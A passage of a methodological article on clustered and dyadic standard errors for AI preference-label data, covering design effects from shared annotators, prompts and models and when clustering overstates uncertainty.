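Here $V_m$ puts all labels that involve member $m$ into one cluster and treats the others as independent. $V_{\text{pair}}$ clusters labels on the same two members, and $V_0$ treats every label as independent. Each label's square appears in all $M$ of the $V_m$ terms, so subtracting $V_{\text{pair}}$ once and $V_0$ a total of $M-2$ times leaves one copy. The product of two different labels on the same two members appears in two of the $V_m$ terms, one for each member, so subtracting $V_{\text{pair}}$ leaves one copy.

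Dyadic clustering can greatly increase a standard error. Aronow and colleagues reanalysed a well-known study of armed disputes, with 39,988 yearly observations on pairs drawn from 146 states. The coefficient on joint membership of international organisations was −0.011. Its standard error was 0.002 without clustering, 0.005 with clustering by pair of states, and 0.008 with dyadic clustering. The estimate was more than five standard errors from zero without clustering, but it was no longer statistically significant at conventional levels with dyadic clustering.

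### Annotators and prompts are two populations

Preference labels don't need dyadic clustering, even though each belongs to an annotator-prompt pair, because an annotator can never occupy the prompt's position. The cases $i = l$ and $j = k$ therefore never arise. The remaining cases are a shared annotator and a shared prompt, which two-way clustering already covers.

The dyadic calculation treats Dana, Eli, Fay and the four prompts as seven members. The squared residual sums total 8 for the annotators and 1 for the prompts, and subtracting the sum of the twelve squared residuals once gives $8 + 1 - 3 = 6$. The two-way calculation has the same three terms, so it also gives 6.

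Data that link two separate populations are called bipartite. Graham (2020), in *Sparse network asymptotics for logistic regression*, studies consumers choosing whether to buy each of many books, an example with the same structure as preference labels. Two purchase decisions can be correlated if they involve the same consumer or the same book, even after accounting for everything recorded about the consumers and books. *Modeling Bipartite Dynamic Networks* (2026) describes the same pattern for countries and industries, and notes that some forms of dependence found within a single population don't apply to bipartite data.

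Researchers have often confused the two estimators. Tabord-Meehan (2017), in *Inference with Dyadic Data*, observes that many papers assume dyadic dependence but then compute two-way standard errors. Even Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2011) described Fafchamps and Gubert's estimator as the two-way one, and Cameron and Miller say they understood the difference only after publication. The mistake generally makes standard errors too small in data on trade between countries, but it is harmless for annotators and prompts because the two estimators coincide there.

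### Shared responses and shared models

The dyadic dependence in preference data is between the items that annotators compare. A response can be first in one pair and second in another, and so can the model that wrote it.

Clustering by prompt already accounts for a response that appears in several pairs for the same prompt. Ranking four responses gives six pairs and therefore 36 products, a layout that Cameron and Miller tabulate for four countries. Two-way clustering on the first and second positions keeps 22 of the products, dyadic clustering keeps 30, and clustering by prompt keeps all 36. The six products that only prompt clustering keeps come from combining pairs such as 1–2 and 3–4, which share a prompt but no response. An analyst who clusters by prompt therefore doesn't need to know which responses were reused.

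Another drawback of clustering on the two positions is that the standard error can depend on the order in which a dataset lists two responses, which is often arbitrary for preference labels. Swapping the responses in some rows changes which labels share a first or second member, even though it leaves the estimated weight on length unchanged. Dyadic clustering and clustering by prompt give the same standard error in either order.

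Models are harder to handle because they appear across prompts. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,113 Compar:IA votes on 116 models, so the average model was in about 2,400 votes, nearly all of them on different prompts. Their regression has a coefficient for each model, which accounts for the model's general tendency to win but not for differences between models in how length affects that tendency. For example, one model's longer answers may contain more substance, while another's contain more padding. This would affect the contributions of every vote involving the model, but the intervals come from resampling individual votes, which treats them as independent.

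Cameron and Miller found a similar problem in trade data. Even with a separate coefficient for each pair of countries and for each country in each year, standard errors that ignored dyadic dependence could be several times too small. The effect may not be as large for language models, but the trade results show that coefficients for individual members don't necessarily remove dyadic dependence. The Compar:IA data have no user identifiers, but they record which models competed in each vote, so an analyst could check how large the effect is there.

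Whether to cluster by model depends on which models the conclusion covers. If it covers only these 116 models, they are the whole population, and a repeat of the study would change only the users and prompts. If the weight on length will guide the training of future models, the 116 are a sample, and dyadic clustering by model is appropriate. For most training signals, we think the second case is closer to how developers would use the result, although models chosen by a public website are not a random sample of future ones.

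Dyadic clustering by model is feasible only with enough models. If every pairing of 116 models were equally common, about 3% of products would involve a shared model. With MT-Bench's six models, the figure would be 60%. Since all the products add up to zero, an estimator that keeps most of them can't be trusted. With six models, it is more realistic to restrict the conclusion to those models.

To allow for new annotators, prompts and models at once, an analyst can apply the same rule and keep the product of any two labels that share an annotator, a prompt or a model. Cameron and colleagues give a formula for three ordinary dimensions, which needs seven variances, but it doesn't quite fit here because models can appear in either position. It is simpler to go through the pairs of labels directly and count each product once.

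### Which level to cluster on

When one kind of cluster sits entirely inside another, the larger one is enough. In nested data such as PRISM, two labels on the same prompt always come from the same annotator, so the labels that share both are simply the labels that share a prompt. $V_{\text{both}}$ then equals $V_{\text{prompt}}$, and

$$V_{\text{two-way}} = V_{\text{annotator}} + V_{\text{prompt}} - V_{\text{prompt}} = V_{\text{annotator}}$$

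Two-way clustering only adds computation here, though the result can differ slightly if the software applies different small-sample factors to the terms. Community Alignment mixes the two layouts, and the same cancellation happens separately for each prompt. A prompt that only one annotator saw adds the same amount to $V_{\text{prompt}}$ and $V_{\text{both}}$, so only prompts that several people judged can make the two-way variance differ from the annotator variance. An analyst can therefore apply the two-way formula to the whole dataset without first separating shared prompts from private ones.

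The same reasoning helps in choosing whether to cluster by prompt or by response pair. Every response pair belongs to one prompt, so clustering by prompt keeps all the products that clustering by response pair keeps, plus the products for different pairs on the same prompt. The extra products are worth keeping because two pairs may share a response, and even if they don't, a prompt that asks for a one-line answer can make annotators prefer the shorter response in both.

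The choice of clusters can matter a lot in MT-Bench. Its six models allow 15 pairings on each of 80 questions, so clustering by response pair could produce 1,200 clusters. But each response can appear in five of the 15 pairs, and this method would treat those five as independent. Clustering by prompt avoids that assumption and gives only 80 clusters, one per question.

The main drawback of larger clusters is a noisier variance estimate, because there are fewer of them. This is a minor concern in MultiPref, which has thousands of prompts. We would cluster by response pair only if the conclusion were limited to the same prompts with newly generated responses, and if no response appeared in more than one pair.

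Sometimes even the prompt is too small a cluster. All the estimators described here drop the products of labels that share no member, so they miss any dependence between those labels. *Inference in Linear Dyadic Data Models with Network Spillovers* (Canen and Sugiura, 2022) examined whether members of the European Parliament who sit next to each other vote alike. Two members who aren't neighbours can still influence each other through the people between them. The dyadic variance estimate was about 22% smaller than one that allowed for these indirect links, which corresponds to a standard error about 12% too small.

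Preference labels can also be linked indirectly, through near-identical prompts or a shared vendor. An analyst can put near-identical prompts into one cluster and calculate the two-way standard error as before. Clustering by vendor is harder, because a dataset with two vendors has only two clusters, too few for any of these formulas.

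## How far off can the ordinary standard error be?

When a release has no annotator identifiers, as with HH-RLHF, we can only predict how far off the ordinary standard error would be. The prediction is also useful when identifiers exist, because it shows which kinds of overlap matter and which hardly do.

### The design effect of a mean

Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, derived the variance of an average when every observation belongs to two overlapping groups, such as film ratings that each involve a customer and a film. Preference labels have the same structure. Suppose each label records whether the longer response won, and write it as a sum:

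$$y_i = \mu + A_i + P_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall win rate of the longer response. $A_i$ is the lasting tendency of the annotator who gave label $i$ to choose longer responses more or less often than average, and $P_i$ is the corresponding tendency of the response pair. $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else, including lapses of attention and an annotator's reaction to a particular pair. We treat these parts as independent, so their variances add up to the variance of a label, $\sigma^2$. The variance shares $a$ and $b$ are the fractions of $\sigma^2$ that come from annotators and response pairs, respectively.

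All $n_a$ labels from one annotator contain the same $A$. It therefore appears $n_a$ times in the sum of the labels and contributes $n_a^2$ times its variance. If those labels had come from $n_a$ different people, their separate tendencies would have contributed only $n_a$ times that variance. The same reasoning applies to the $n_p$ labels on one response pair, so the mean of $n$ labels has variance

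$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\Big(a\sum n_a^2 + b\sum n_p^2 + (1-a-b)\,n\Big).$$

The naive variance is $\sigma^2/n$. Dividing the correct variance by the naive one gives the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + a\left(\frac{\sum n_a^2}{n} - 1\right) + b\left(\frac{\sum n_p^2}{n} - 1\right)$$

The quantity $\sum n_a^2/n$ is the average, over all labels, of the number of labels given by the same annotator. If every annotator gives the same number of labels, it equals that number, and if that number is 1, the annotator term disappears. When workloads are unequal, it is larger than the mean number of labels per annotator, so a calculation that uses the mean understates how far off the ordinary standard error is.

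In the Netflix data that Owen analysed, this quantity is about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. If films accounted for only a thousandth of the variance in ratings, the correct standard error of the average rating would be about 7.6 times the naive one.

Each further kind of overlap adds a term of the same form. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk applied the version with a single kind of group to annotators who work under shared conditions. Suppose two vendors each supplied half of a dataset as large as MultiPref. If the conclusion were meant to cover other vendors, a vendor share of 0.001 would add about 21 to the design effect.

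### MultiPref's numbers

MultiPref has about 184 labels per annotator and four per response pair. We don't know its variance shares, so we assume 0.01 for annotators and 0.20 for response pairs:

$$1 + 0.01 \times 183.3 + 0.20 \times 3 = 1 + 1.83 + 0.60 = 3.43$$

The correct standard error is $\sqrt{3.43} \approx 1.85$ times the ordinary one, so MultiPref's 41,844 labels give the same precision for the mean as about 12,200 independent labels.

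The annotator share is only a twentieth of the pair share, but it adds three times as much to the design effect because each annotator gives many more labels than each pair receives. The pair share would have to be 0.61 to add as much. Two response pairs on the same prompt may also be related, which requires a prompt term. A prompt share of 0.05 would add another 0.34 to the design effect, since each prompt has about eight labels.

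The next table shows the effect of the annotator term alone, using the average number of labels per annotator in four datasets. Its last three columns give the correct standard error divided by the naive one.

| Dataset | Labels per annotator | Annotator share 0.001 | Annotator share 0.01 | Annotator share 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 19 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| Community Alignment | 65 | 1.03 | 1.28 | 2.05 |
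| MultiPref | 184 | 1.09 | 1.68 | 3.19 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,473 | 1.57 | 3.96 | 8.64 |

An annotator share of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any one person's labels. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, a label has variance $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. One per cent of that is 0.0024, so the rate at which each annotator prefers the longer response has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across annotators. Over 184 labels, chance alone would move an individual's observed rate by about 3.6 points, so most annotators' rates would not stand out.

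By comparison, the annotator share was one sixth in the earlier example, where each person chose the longer response either 80% or 40% of the time.

The corrected standard error can be small even when it is much larger than the naive one. At a win rate of 60%, the naive standard error for all of MultiPref is 0.24 percentage points and the corrected one is 0.44, so it would still be clear that longer responses win more often than not. The ratio between the two also changes in subsets of the data. In a random 5% of the response pairs, with all 227 annotators still present, each annotator would have about nine labels. The design effect would fall to 1.68 and the standard-error ratio to 1.30, although the corrected standard error would rise to 1.4 points. An analyst therefore can't compute one correction factor for a dataset and apply it to every subset.

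### Feature weights and lasting habits

The formula for the mean doesn't apply unchanged to a feature's weight, because some lasting habits barely affect a weight. Suppose an annotator tends to choose the response on the left. This habit raises every residual by some amount $h$, so in a regression on length it adds $h x_i$ to each label's contribution, where $x_i$ is the left response's length minus the right one's. If the form shuffles the two sides at random, $x_i$ is as likely to be positive as negative, and the additions mostly cancel. When every length difference is one unit, the additions from 184 labels typically total about $14h$ in size, because $\sqrt{184}$ is about 14, compared with $184h$ if the longer response were always on the left.

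A taste for length doesn't cancel in this way. If an annotator's weight on length is higher than average by $u$, the residual is higher when the left response is longer and lower when it is shorter. Each label's contribution therefore changes by an amount proportional to $u x_i^2$, which always has the same sign as $u$. As a result, 184 labels from that person all push the estimate in the same direction, even when the sides are shuffled.

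Suppose the annotators' own weights have standard deviation $\tau$, and $G$ annotators give equal numbers of labels. The estimated weight is then roughly the average of $G$ personal weights, each measured with some error. More labels shrink the measurement error, but they can't make these $G$ people more representative of everyone else. However many labels they give, the standard error stays above

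$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{G}}.$$

A naive standard error keeps shrinking past this floor as labels accumulate.

Whether the left-hand habit cancels out depends on how the responses are shuffled. Jha reports that MultiPref's labels favour response B over response A by 1.78 to 1. Annotators may tend to choose B, or better or longer responses may have appeared in that position more often. In the second case, length and position would be related, and annotators' individual position habits could affect the estimated weight on length. Adding a position term to the regression removes the average habit, but not the differences between annotators.

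### How much do people differ over length?

Chen and colleagues estimate $\tau$ from PRISM, in which participants rated responses from 1 to 100. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 5.56 more points on average. They then fitted a model in which the weight on length varied between participants and between each participant's conversations. The participants' weights had a standard deviation of 4.39 points. If these weights are normally distributed, about a tenth of participants reward shorter answers, close to the 9% that Fradkin and colleagues estimated for Arena users.

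Chen and colleagues examined twelve features, and five showed lasting differences between people after a correction for multiple testing. For each of these five, the table gives the average weight, the spread between people, and the resulting floor at the annotator counts of PRISM, MultiPref and InstructGPT. All figures are in rating points per standard deviation of the feature.

| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation between people | Floor, 1,396 people | Floor, 227 people | Floor, 40 people |
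|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 4.39 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | 3.43 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | 1.97 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Coherence | 1.58 | 2.72 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Density of numbers and names | −0.51 | 2.42 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

For length, the floor is only 2% of the average weight with 1,396 people, 5% with 227 and 12% with 40. Labels from even 40 annotators could show that people reward length, but we could not estimate the weight precisely from them, because a 95% interval at the floor would still run from about 4.2 to 6.9.

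The density of numbers and names, by contrast, has an average weight only 1.3 times the floor for 40 people, so no number of labels from 40 people could reliably distinguish such a weight from zero. With enough labels, it would still appear significant in a naive analysis. This error is most likely for features with a small average weight and a wide spread of tastes.

Most of the uncertainty in PRISM came from noise in the ratings, since each participant rated only about 21 of the responses in the analysis. The standard error for length, clustered by participant, was 0.31, and the floor was 0.12, so differences in taste accounted for only about a seventh of the variance.

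Three findings support the 4.39. Chen and colleagues tested for personal weights by comparing the model with one that had none. The test statistic was 103, whereas the largest value in 100 datasets simulated without personal weights was 5.7. Allowing for the length and subject of people's prompts barely changed the estimated spread. Participants whose written comments in earlier conversations asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in later ones, which would be hard to explain if tastes didn't persist.

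The size of the spread in personal weights is much less certain than its existence. A method with fewer assumptions estimated their variance at 5.9, with a 95% interval from −10.2 to 19.9. The main model's estimate, $4.39^2$ or about 19.3, is near the top of that interval. A variance of 5.9 would mean a standard deviation of 2.4, and the floors for length would be a little over half as high as those in the table.

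Applying these results to choices adds further uncertainty because rating points have no direct equivalent in a Bradley-Terry regression. The ratio of the spread to the average, about 0.75 to 0.8 here, carries over better. The participants were also judging short answers from late-2023 models, and people who like an extra sentence in a 57-word answer may not like an extra page.

We can use these estimates to judge whether our assumed annotator share of 0.01 was reasonable. Chen and colleagues scaled each participant's ratings to a standard deviation of one, and the spread of personal weights was then 0.171. Its square, about 0.03, is roughly the share of rating variance due to different tastes for length. In the Arena estimates by Fradkin and colleagues, users' win rates for a longer response have a spread of about 7.5 points, which corresponds to a similar share of 0.02, though some of this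 variation may be temporary.

MultiPref has 184 labels per annotator, so shares of 0.02 and 0.03 would make the naive standard error too small by factors of about 2.2 and 2.5, before counting any dependence within response pairs. Our assumption of 0.01 therefore looks cautious for length, but it could be too high for a feature on which people have similar tastes.

### Disagreement between MultiPref's annotators

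Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk remark that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators, by which they mean different workers who each give one label under the same conditions. The correlation between labels from one person is a separate quantity, and published agreement rates don't reveal it either. MultiPref assumes no variability among annotators within a pool, such as the experts. Jha calls this assumption false because two experts on the same response pair disagree 50.1% of the time. But two people who choose at random also disagree often, so disagreement on one pair doesn't show whether annotators have lasting differences in taste or are just choosing inconsistently.

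Comparing the 49.9% agreement with the agreement expected by chance gives some information about the pair share. If a fifth of labels were ties and the rest favoured B over A by 1.78 to 1, two unrelated labels would match about 39% of the time. The observed agreement is 19% of the way from there to perfect agreement. That figure would be 9% if ties made up 10% of labels, and 22% if they made up 30%. A pair share of 0.20 is therefore plausible but towards the high end. Using 0.09 instead would reduce the MultiPref standard-error ratio only from 1.85 to 1.76, so the uncertainty about pairs matters much less than the uncertainty about annotators.

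Jha also found that, on pairs where each pool was unanimous, experts and crowdworkers gave different labels 23.6% of the time. They picked opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs, and the other differences involved a tie. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and the recruited experts differed on 30.5% of 246 comparable cases and picked opposite winners on 8.5%. The pools in MultiPref disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were close, so the difficulty of comparing similar models doesn't explain the disagreement.

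Switching between the expert and crowdworker pools shifted the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. As a rough check, if labels are independent and each model appears in a third of the 10,461 comparisons, a model's win rate in each pool has a naive standard error of at most 0.85 points, and the difference between pools has one of at most 1.2. The standard deviation of the observed shifts is about 1.6 times that limit, a variance ratio of 2.5. Lasting differences between individual annotators or a real difference between experts and crowdworkers could cause this excess. Six win rates are too few to tell which, or to rule out chance with much confidence.

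The six models nevertheless ranked the same in both pools. Jha attributes this largely to the gaps between the models. The closest pair was 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places, and at least one model changed rank in 28% of resampled datasets. With shifts of the same size, the chance that at least one model changes rank would rise to 86% for ten models and over 99.9% for twenty. These extrapolations assume that shifts are independent across models, which Jha could check only with six. A ranking that stays the same when the annotators change therefore isn't evidence that individual labels, or weights estimated from them, would also stay the same.

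### Large annotator shares in rating studies

The largest annotator share of variance measured in this literature, 29.1%, comes from a panel of only three people. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had eight language models summarise the emotion of each of 290 sentences in emojis. Three Bangla speakers rated every summary on a scale from 1 to 5, for a total of 6,960 ratings. Sentences accounted for 7.3% of the variance, annotators' differing reactions to particular sentences for 22.9%, and residual noise for 32.6%.

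Each annotator gave 2,320 ratings. With a share of 0.291, the annotator term alone gives a design effect of about 676 for the overall mean rating, so the naive standard error would be too small by a factor of 26. The annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, so one was much more generous than the others. Generosity raises the ratings of both responses in a pair, so it cancels when the annotator chooses between them. We therefore don't expect the design effect for preference labels to be nearly this large.

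Other lasting differences in the emoji study would still matter if the annotators chose between outputs instead of rating them. The annotators disagreed about which models were better. The variance from these disagreements was only about a tenth of the residual noise, but each annotator rated each model 290 times, and averaging those ratings reduced the noise without reducing the disagreements. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three annotators as the only people of interest, 19 of the 28 differences between models were significant. When they treated them as a sample of possible annotators, none was significant, and the standard errors of the differences were about 5.6 times as large.

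The annotators also differed in how much they liked longer output. For each extra emoji, one rated a summary 0.085 points higher, another 0.329 points higher and the third 0.024 points lower. The pooled estimate was 0.159, with a reported standard error of 0.015. The three slopes have a standard deviation of 0.18, which gives a floor for the standard error of $0.18/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.10. This floor is seven times the reported standard error, and the pooled estimate is about 1.5 times the floor.

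The reported figure came from a model that already gave each annotator a separate average rating. That model allows for some annotators being more generous than others, but not for their different tastes in length, so it leaves the floor out. The same problem arises with preference data if an analyst adds annotator intercepts to a regression and assumes that this accounts for shared annotators. The numbers themselves don't apply to preference data in general, because three people give only a very rough estimate of how much a population varies, and emoji summaries are an unusual task.

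Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed 13,036 ratings of how offensive online comments were, from 262 annotators. Using a model that allowed for differences between comments but not between annotators, they found significant effects of annotators' age, race and education. When they added an intercept for each annotator, the standard errors became about 3.6 times as large, and none of those effects remained significant. For example, Black annotators' ratings were 0.18 points higher than the reference group's in the first model, with a standard error of 0.045. The estimate barely changed in the second model, but its standard error rose to 0.160.

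The annotators gave about 50 ratings each, and a standard-error ratio of 3.6 corresponds to a design effect of nearly 13. These figures imply an annotator share of about 0.24 after removing differences between comments. That is close to the emoji study's 0.291. Much of it probably also reflects where people place themselves on a rating scale, which a choice between two responses would cancel.

The result is more relevant to contrasts between groups of annotators, such as experts and crowdworkers. A person's group is the same for every label they give, so extra labels from the same people can't average out the individual differences within each group. None of the annotator share that remains in preference labels cancels in the contrast. With a share of 0.01 and 184 labels per annotator, the annotator term alone makes the standard error of the contrast 1.68 times the naive one, before accounting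 for any cancellation of differences between response pairs.

### When people disagree with themselves

Some of the variation between labels comes from people changing their minds. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where an annotator had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such cases had ratings at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 cases had a gap that large. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

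Inconsistency of this sort makes estimates noisier, but the naive standard error already accounts for it because the noise is independent from label to label. For a given total variance, the more of it comes from this inconsistency, the less comes from annotators' lasting tastes and the smaller the design effect. If every annotator answered entirely at random, the naive standard error would be correct, even though the labels would be useless for training.

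Ghafouri and colleagues found that in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. The two groups' ratings weren't scattered around the same view, so averaging more ratings from the noisier people wouldn't close the gap. This is again a difference in the level of ratings, so it may disappear when people choose between two responses. The inconsistency may shrink too, because someone who scores everything 15 points lower on a bad day will still choose the same winner unless the two responses were close. We therefore can't estimate from these repeat ratings how often people would reverse a preference label.

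### A test for lasting differences

A permutation test can detect lasting differences between annotators without a model of their causes. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applied one to the written explanations that people gave for their labels. In one dataset, four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another. In a second, four judged whether two sentences were paraphrases. The test kept each item's four explanations together but shuffled the annotators' names among them. Across 5,000 shuffles, the average difference between annotators was substantially smaller than in the real data. The annotators therefore had persistent habits that the content of the items couldn't explain.

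These habits were much easier to detect across many explanations than in one. In the first dataset, a classifier named the right annotator from a single explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 explanations from the same person, it was right 96% of the time. A small annotator share distorts the ordinary standard error in the same way, by adding up over many labels. The finding doesn't show that preference labels have such a share, since annotators with recognisable writing styles may not differ in which responses they prefer.

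The method is easier to carry over to preference labels than the finding is. In MultiPref, an analyst could calculate how often each annotator chose the longer response, then shuffle the annotators' names among the labels for each response pair and recalculate the rates. Shuffling experts and crowdworkers separately would keep a difference between the two pools from being mistaken for a difference between individuals. If annotators have no lasting differences in how often they favor longer responses, the real rates should vary about as much as the shuffled ones.

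MultiPref has enough labels for this test to detect even a small share. With 184 labels per annotator, a share of 0.01 would make the variance of the real rates about 2.8 times that of the shuffled rates. The variance of 227 rates has a sampling error of about 9%, so a difference that large would be easy to detect. Even a share of 0.002 would raise the variance by 37%, about four times the sampling error.

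## When does clustering make the standard error too large?

Most of the examples so far involve standard errors that are too small, but they can also be too large. The naive formula overstates the uncertainty of a comparison when it ignores something that both sides share. Clustering overstates the uncertainty when it allows for new annotators or prompts but the conclusion only concerns the ones in the dataset.

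### Experts and crowdworkers on the same response pairs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether experts choose the longer response more often than crowdworkers do. In MultiPref, both groups label the same response pairs, so the effect of one response being plainly better cancels when the developer subtracts one group's rate of choosing the longer response from the other's.

With $a$ and $b$ again standing for the variance shares of annotators and response pairs, and $n_a$ for the number of labels per annotator, the design effect for the difference is

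$$1 + a(n_a - 1) - b.$$

For the overall win rate, a pair share of 0.20 added 0.60 to the design effect. Here it subtracts 0.20, because the pair's effect cancels but the naive variance still includes it as noise in every label. If annotators had no lasting differences, the design effect would be 0.80 and the correct standard error would be 0.89 times the naive one.

Annotators' own tendencies don't cancel in this contrast. With an annotator share of 0.01 and 184 labels per annotator, they alone raise the standard-error ratio to 1.68, and using the same pairs lowers it only to 1.62. An annotator share of 0.0011 would be enough to offset that reduction. We therefore doubt that the naive standard error is too large for this contrast in MultiPref. It would be slightly too large in a study with the same variance shares but ten labels per annotator, where the ratio is 0.94.

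The cancellation may also be incomplete, because a pair can affect the two groups differently. For example, experts may notice a coding error that crowdworkers miss. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a pair's effects on experts and on crowdworkers, the last term changes from $-b$ to $+b(1-2\rho)$. Sharing pairs then reduces the variance only if $\rho$ is above one half.

This affects the earlier comparison of six models' win rates under the two pools. The shifts in win rates between pools had about 2.5 times the variance expected from independent labels. If pair effects cancel completely and the pair share is 0.20, the ratio rises to about 3.1, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the shifts.

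Comparisons within one annotator work the same way. Suppose a developer asks whether people favour longer responses more on coding prompts than on other prompts. If every annotator labels as many coding prompts as other prompts, each annotator's general taste for length cancels. The remaining annotator effect comes from differences between annotators in how much their taste for length changes between the two kinds of prompt.

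### Two reward models on the same labels

The question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends for benchmarks also works for two reward models that predict the same held-out labels. The difference between two average scores on the same $n$ items has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s_A - \bar s_B) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}$$

For reward models, $s_A$ is 1 if model A predicts the label correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the covariance term halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

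Suppose there are 2,000 held-out labels. Models A and B are both right on 66% of them and both wrong on 24%, while only A is right on 6% and only B is right on 4%. A's accuracy is therefore 72% and B's is 70%. If we treat the two accuracies as independent, the standard error of their difference is 1.43 points, and A's lead is 1.4 standard errors. The paired formula gives a standard error of 0.71 points, which makes the lead 2.8 standard errors. Separate error bars around each model's accuracy would not show this smaller standard error.

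Pairing doesn't remove every effect of shared annotators. In the example, only the 200 labels that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to A's lead. If A favours longer responses more than B does, many of those 200 labels will concern length, and an annotator who prefers long responses will repeatedly agree with A. An analyst should therefore calculate the difference between the models' scores on each label and cluster those differences by annotator and prompt. With 227 annotators, an annotator share of 0.05 in the differences would raise the standard error from 0.71 to about 0.83 points, still well below 1.43.

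*ResponseRank* draws a new test set of 2,000 response pairs for each random seed, so it is best to compare two of its reward models within a seed, where both are tested on the same pairs. Its test labels are majority votes, so the results on two pairs can be correlated if even one person voted on both.

### Which annotators does the conclusion cover?

Clustering by annotator estimates how much a result would change with new annotators. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers often cluster without asking whether they need to know this. The paper addresses economists, whose clusters are usually places such as states. Its framework assumes a finite population, with uncertainty from sampling, which determines the clusters and people in the data, and from assignment, which determines who receives the treatment being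 studied. Correlation within clusters is not by itself a reason to cluster.

To apply this to the weight on length, we can take each annotator as a cluster, each label as a unit, and whether the left response is longer as the treatment. If the form shuffles the sides at random, each annotator gets a random mix of both cases, so the treatment isn't clustered.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in an earlier draft with the same title, state exact conditions. A study can ignore clustering in either of two cases:

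- It samples from every cluster in the population, and the treatment isn't clustered.
- The treatment has the same effect on everyone, and it isn't clustered.

The usual clustered standard error is approximately right if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The treatment has the same effect on everyone.
- The study samples only a small fraction of the clusters in the population.
- The study samples so few units from each cluster that there is at most one per cluster, in which case clustering makes no difference.

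Outside these cases, the clustered standard error is generally too large. Annotators differ in how much they prefer longer responses, and most datasets have many labels per annotator, so whether the clustered standard error is too large usually depends on the fraction of annotators sampled.

The 2022 version expresses the correct variance as a weighted average. If $q$ is the fraction of the population's clusters in the sample,

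$$V_{\text{correct}} = q\,V_{\text{all clusters observed}} + (1-q)\,V_{\text{clustered}}.$$

With the earlier MultiPref assumptions of an annotator share of 0.01 and a pair share of 0.20, the two-way design effect was 3.43. If the conclusion covers only the 227 annotators, their lasting differences no longer add error, and this formula gives a design effect of $1 + 0.60 - 0.01 = 1.59$.

| Annotators the conclusion covers | Fraction in the sample | Correct standard error ÷ naive |
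|---|---|---|
| 227 (the panel itself) | 100% | 1.26 |
| 454 | 50% | 1.58 |
| 2,270 | 10% | 1.80 |
| Millions | almost 0% | 1.85 |

The two-way standard error, which is 1.85 times the naive one, is 47% too large for a conclusion about the panel alone. For a conclusion about a population ten times the size of the panel, it is only 3% too large, so adjusting for the panel's share of the population matters only when that share is large.

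In the earlier twelve-label example, the standard error clustered by annotator, 0.236, is appropriate for a conclusion about annotators in general. For a conclusion about those three people on new prompts, the correct standard error is clustered by prompt alone and is 0.083. Both 0.236 and the naive standard error of 0.144 are then too large. The naive one counts as random noise the fixed difference between Dana, who always chose the longer response, and Fay, who never did.

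### The data can't decide

In the 2017 draft, Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of ten million people in 100 equal clusters. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the others, so the average effect was zero. They repeatedly sampled 1% of the people at random and assigned the treatment by coin flip. The unclustered 95% intervals contained the true effect 95.0% of the time, while the much wider clustered intervals always contained it.

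If the 100 clusters had instead been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been about right and the unclustered one far too small. The sample could look identical in both cases. In the draft's words, "both standard errors are correct, but for different estimands" (an estimand is the quantity a study tries to estimate). *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) gives the same advice for experiments that start from a sample of clusters. Researchers need to account for the clustered sampling only if they want the average effect in the population rather than in their sample.

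Assignment is different, because you can see from the data whether the treatment varies between clusters. Suppose a developer randomly gives half of a panel of annotators new instructions and compares the two halves' labels. All of a person's labels then have the same treatment, and repeating the experiment would give the new instructions to different people. The developer should therefore cluster by annotator, even if the conclusion is only about the panel. If the labeling form instead chose the instructions at random for each label, a conclusion about the panel alone wouldn't require clustering by annotator.

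When the treatment is only partly clustered, the clustered and unclustered standard errors can both be wrong. Abadie and colleagues ran a simulation based on 2.6 million Americans in 52 clusters (the states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico). Every sample included everyone, but the share who attended college, which was the treatment, varied between clusters. The unclustered standard error was less than a third of the correct one, and the clustered one was more than seven times too large.

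### Annotators and prompts together

Yap (2023), in *Design-Based Multi-Way Clustering*, extends this framework to two overlapping kinds of cluster. Xu and Yap (2024), in *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality*, extend it further to estimators that include logistic regression, and so to the weight on length in a Bradley-Terry model. Their results assume that two observations are independent if they share neither kind of cluster. An analyst then needs two-way clustering only in these cases:

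- The study samples some but not all of the clusters of both kinds.
- The treatment is clustered in both ways.
- The sampling is clustered in one way and the treatment in the other.

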